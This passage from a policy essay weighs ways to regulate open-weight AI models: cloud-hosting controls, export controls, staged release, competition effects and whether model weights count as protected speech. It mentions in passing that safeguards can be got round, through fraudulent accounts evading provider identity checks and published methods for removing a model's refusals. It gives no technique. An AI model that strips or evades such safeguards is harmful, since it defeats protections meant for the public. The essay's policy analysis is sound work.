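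Sellers are also fairly easy to find, because they need customers, a way to take payments and usually some advertising. Pressure from payment companies made Civitai ban models of real people. The AI Act's ban does much less to stop someone who makes such pictures at home with an adapter, because the Act generally excludes purely personal use.

Criminal law can cover some of what he does next. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent by June 2027. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made publishing them a crime and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. The police still have to find the person, usually after the victim has suffered. Fraud and blackmail laws have the same serious weakness.

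### Which models need a cloud provider?

People who run a very large model usually have to rent somebody else's computers, which gives the owner of those computers some control over what they do. Whether a model needs this depends mainly on how much memory its weights take up. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights need

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 GB.

That would fill 18 processors with 80 GB each, before allowing any memory for the user's text.

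| Model | Compressed weights | Smallest convenient machine |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller gpt-oss | About 14 GB | Good home computer |
| Qwen3.8-27B | About 14 GB | Good home computer |
| Larger gpt-oss | About 65 GB | One 80 GB data-centre processor |
| Kimi K3 | About 1,400 GB | 18 such processors |

Buying 18 processors would cost $450,000 at an assumed $25,000 each, whereas renting them would cost $36 an hour at $2 each. Most people who want to run K3 themselves will therefore rent. The line between models that need a data centre and models that can run at home isn't fixed, because compressing the weights further saves memory, and a patient user can run a model slowly from a computer's ordinary memory or disk. Small models also keep getting better, so in a few years a home computer may be able to run a model with abilities that need a data centre today.

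A cloud company can know much more about how customers use a model if it hosts the model than if it only rents out the chips. A company that sells access to K3 through its own API has much the same control over its customers as Anthropic has over Claude's. A regulator could require hosts to use that control for the most dangerous open models. Moonshot's licence for K3 already singles out large hosting companies to collect revenue, so a safety rule could apply to much the same group.

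A company that only rents out chips normally knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but not what they run. Customers with private data would object if the company looked. Checking the digital fingerprints of customers' files against a list of banned models wouldn't help much, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Comparing the weights themselves would catch many modified versions, but only if the customer let the provider read them.

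Identity checks are less intrusive. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. This would have missed American customers and anyone who only ran a finished model. Looking for unusually large bills wouldn't work either, since AISI needed only about $46 to run a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2. Anthropic's trouble with thousands of fraudulent accounts also suggests that a determined group would get past a simple identity check or go to a provider in another country.

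Cloud controls therefore suit the largest models, which are also the most likely to help with a serious attack. These controls are almost useless against deepfakes, because anyone with a good graphics card can train and run the adapters at home.

### Export controls

Governments have long controlled exports of chips, which customs officers can stop at a border, but a file of weights is much harder to stop. In January 2025 a Biden administration rule put export controls on advanced chips and some closed weights, but excluded weights that anyone could download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that this left most open AI development outside the controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

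Extending controls to open models would require developers to check everyone who downloads one. An article in Just Security argues that this would destroy open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. The controls would also come too late for any model already on foreign computers.

The June 2026 shutdown of two Claude models showed that export controls can at least stop a hosted service. But Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the government's reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain while similar abilities are available elsewhere. Open models make it more likely that they will be available.

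Chip controls work differently because they affect who can train the next model and how many people can run it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they have limited Chinese companies' computing power. They didn't stop DeepSeek from producing highly competitive open models, partly because developers have learned to get more out of each chip. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most plausible chokepoint, but controlling them can only slow the next release and can't withdraw models that are already public.

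### Deciding before publication

Because most controls weaken once people have the weights, some researchers want developers to release models in stages. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness, in which a developer must show that a model is safe enough before giving more people access. A developer might first offer the model through an API, then let selected researchers study the weights, and publish them only if testing found no serious danger. The developer could still withdraw access at either of the first two stages.

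OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest version in February 2019, larger ones over the following months and the full one in November. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University trained and published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. A staged release can therefore delay access to a model, but not for long if other people can easily build the same thing. Training a model like Kimi K3 costs far more, so a delay might last longer today.

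The time before a model's weights are released helps only if developers use it well. They could test modified versions of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They could also let software companies use the hosted version to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers get the weights.

Most developers don't have to do any of this. *Beyond the Binary* notes that one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous, and that Meta released Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, recommends that developers concentrate on safeguards before an open release, because they can monitor little afterwards. Because such rules are voluntary, the developers who most need them are the least likely to follow them.

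### Competition, research and foreign developers

Licensing is expensive, and large companies can afford it most easily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, when it led the industry and had good reason to welcome a rule that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet. If approval takes months, a university or start-up may decide not to publish its weights, and other researchers then can't study them.

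Regulators can reduce this burden by exempting most models. *Beyond the Binary* found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others, so there is little reason to treat them all alike. Hacker and Holweg suggest simpler compliance for small businesses but would keep those businesses liable for harm. Thresholds based on size or spending can miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train, and DeepSeek's success suggests that both measures will become worse guides as training gets more efficient. Tests of ability would be a better guide, though they cost more to run.

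The size of the lost benefit is uncertain too. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of open-weight AI, though it cites a study predicting that open-source software would contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run.

Developers in other countries are a harder problem. If the United States delayed its open models while Chinese companies kept publishing theirs, attackers would use the Chinese ones and American developers would lose users. Export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when people on every continent release and fine-tune models, according to a second article in Just Security.

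A country can regulate its own market. The AI Act applies to a foreign company that offers a model in the EU, and large European businesses and cloud providers have to follow the law wherever a model comes from. This could keep a dangerous model out of most commercial products, but it wouldn't stop an individual from downloading it. Governments can examine a foreign model before its release, as British and American institutes did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. But the institutes had no power to delay the release of the weights, and would have needed China's help to do so.

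Some countries may also be reluctant to depend on hosted American models. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask how a ban on open weights would affect digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it relies on. Foreign customers who lost access to Claude overnight in June have good reason to prefer a model that no other government can switch off.

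### Are weights speech?

A US law that required permission to publish weights would probably face a First Amendment free-speech challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which make people get approval before they publish.

The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when the mathematics student Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required the State Department's permission, which it refused for both the source code and his academic paper about it. A district court held that both were speech, as Lawfare recounts. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, so the case left no binding answer on whether source code is speech.

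Weights may be harder than source code to defend as speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, so a limit on sharing them regulates the dangerous things they make possible, not a message. Courts have upheld such limits even on source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld a ban on a website posting it, because of what the program did.

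Another Lawfare article warns that courts could strike down American rules that aren't precise about which part of an AI system they regulate. Some developers deliberately train a model to express a political viewpoint, and a government that refused to license such a model might be punishing the viewpoint.

Because no human wrote the weights, Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects them. The same fact makes it harder to call the weights somebody's speech. A developer that persuaded a court that it had creative control over the weights would strengthen both its licence and its free-speech case against regulation. If it failed, it could lose on both, although copyright and free speech have different legal tests.

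Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. A licensing law for weights could likewise set clear standards and deadlines, let developers appeal to a judge, and make the government justify a refusal.

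The emergency-order provisions in the July draft of the FRONTIER Act came fairly close to this. The Secretary of Commerce would have to give reasons and bear the burden of justifying them at an expedited hearing, and a provisional order would expire after 45 days. The Trump administration's framework looks much weaker by the same standard because it is unpublished, and a developer who hasn't seen the rules can't show that officials misapplied them.

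A well-designed licensing law might let the government stop a company from publishing dangerous model weights, but it would be much harder to stop a researcher from publishing a paper on how to remove a model's refusals.
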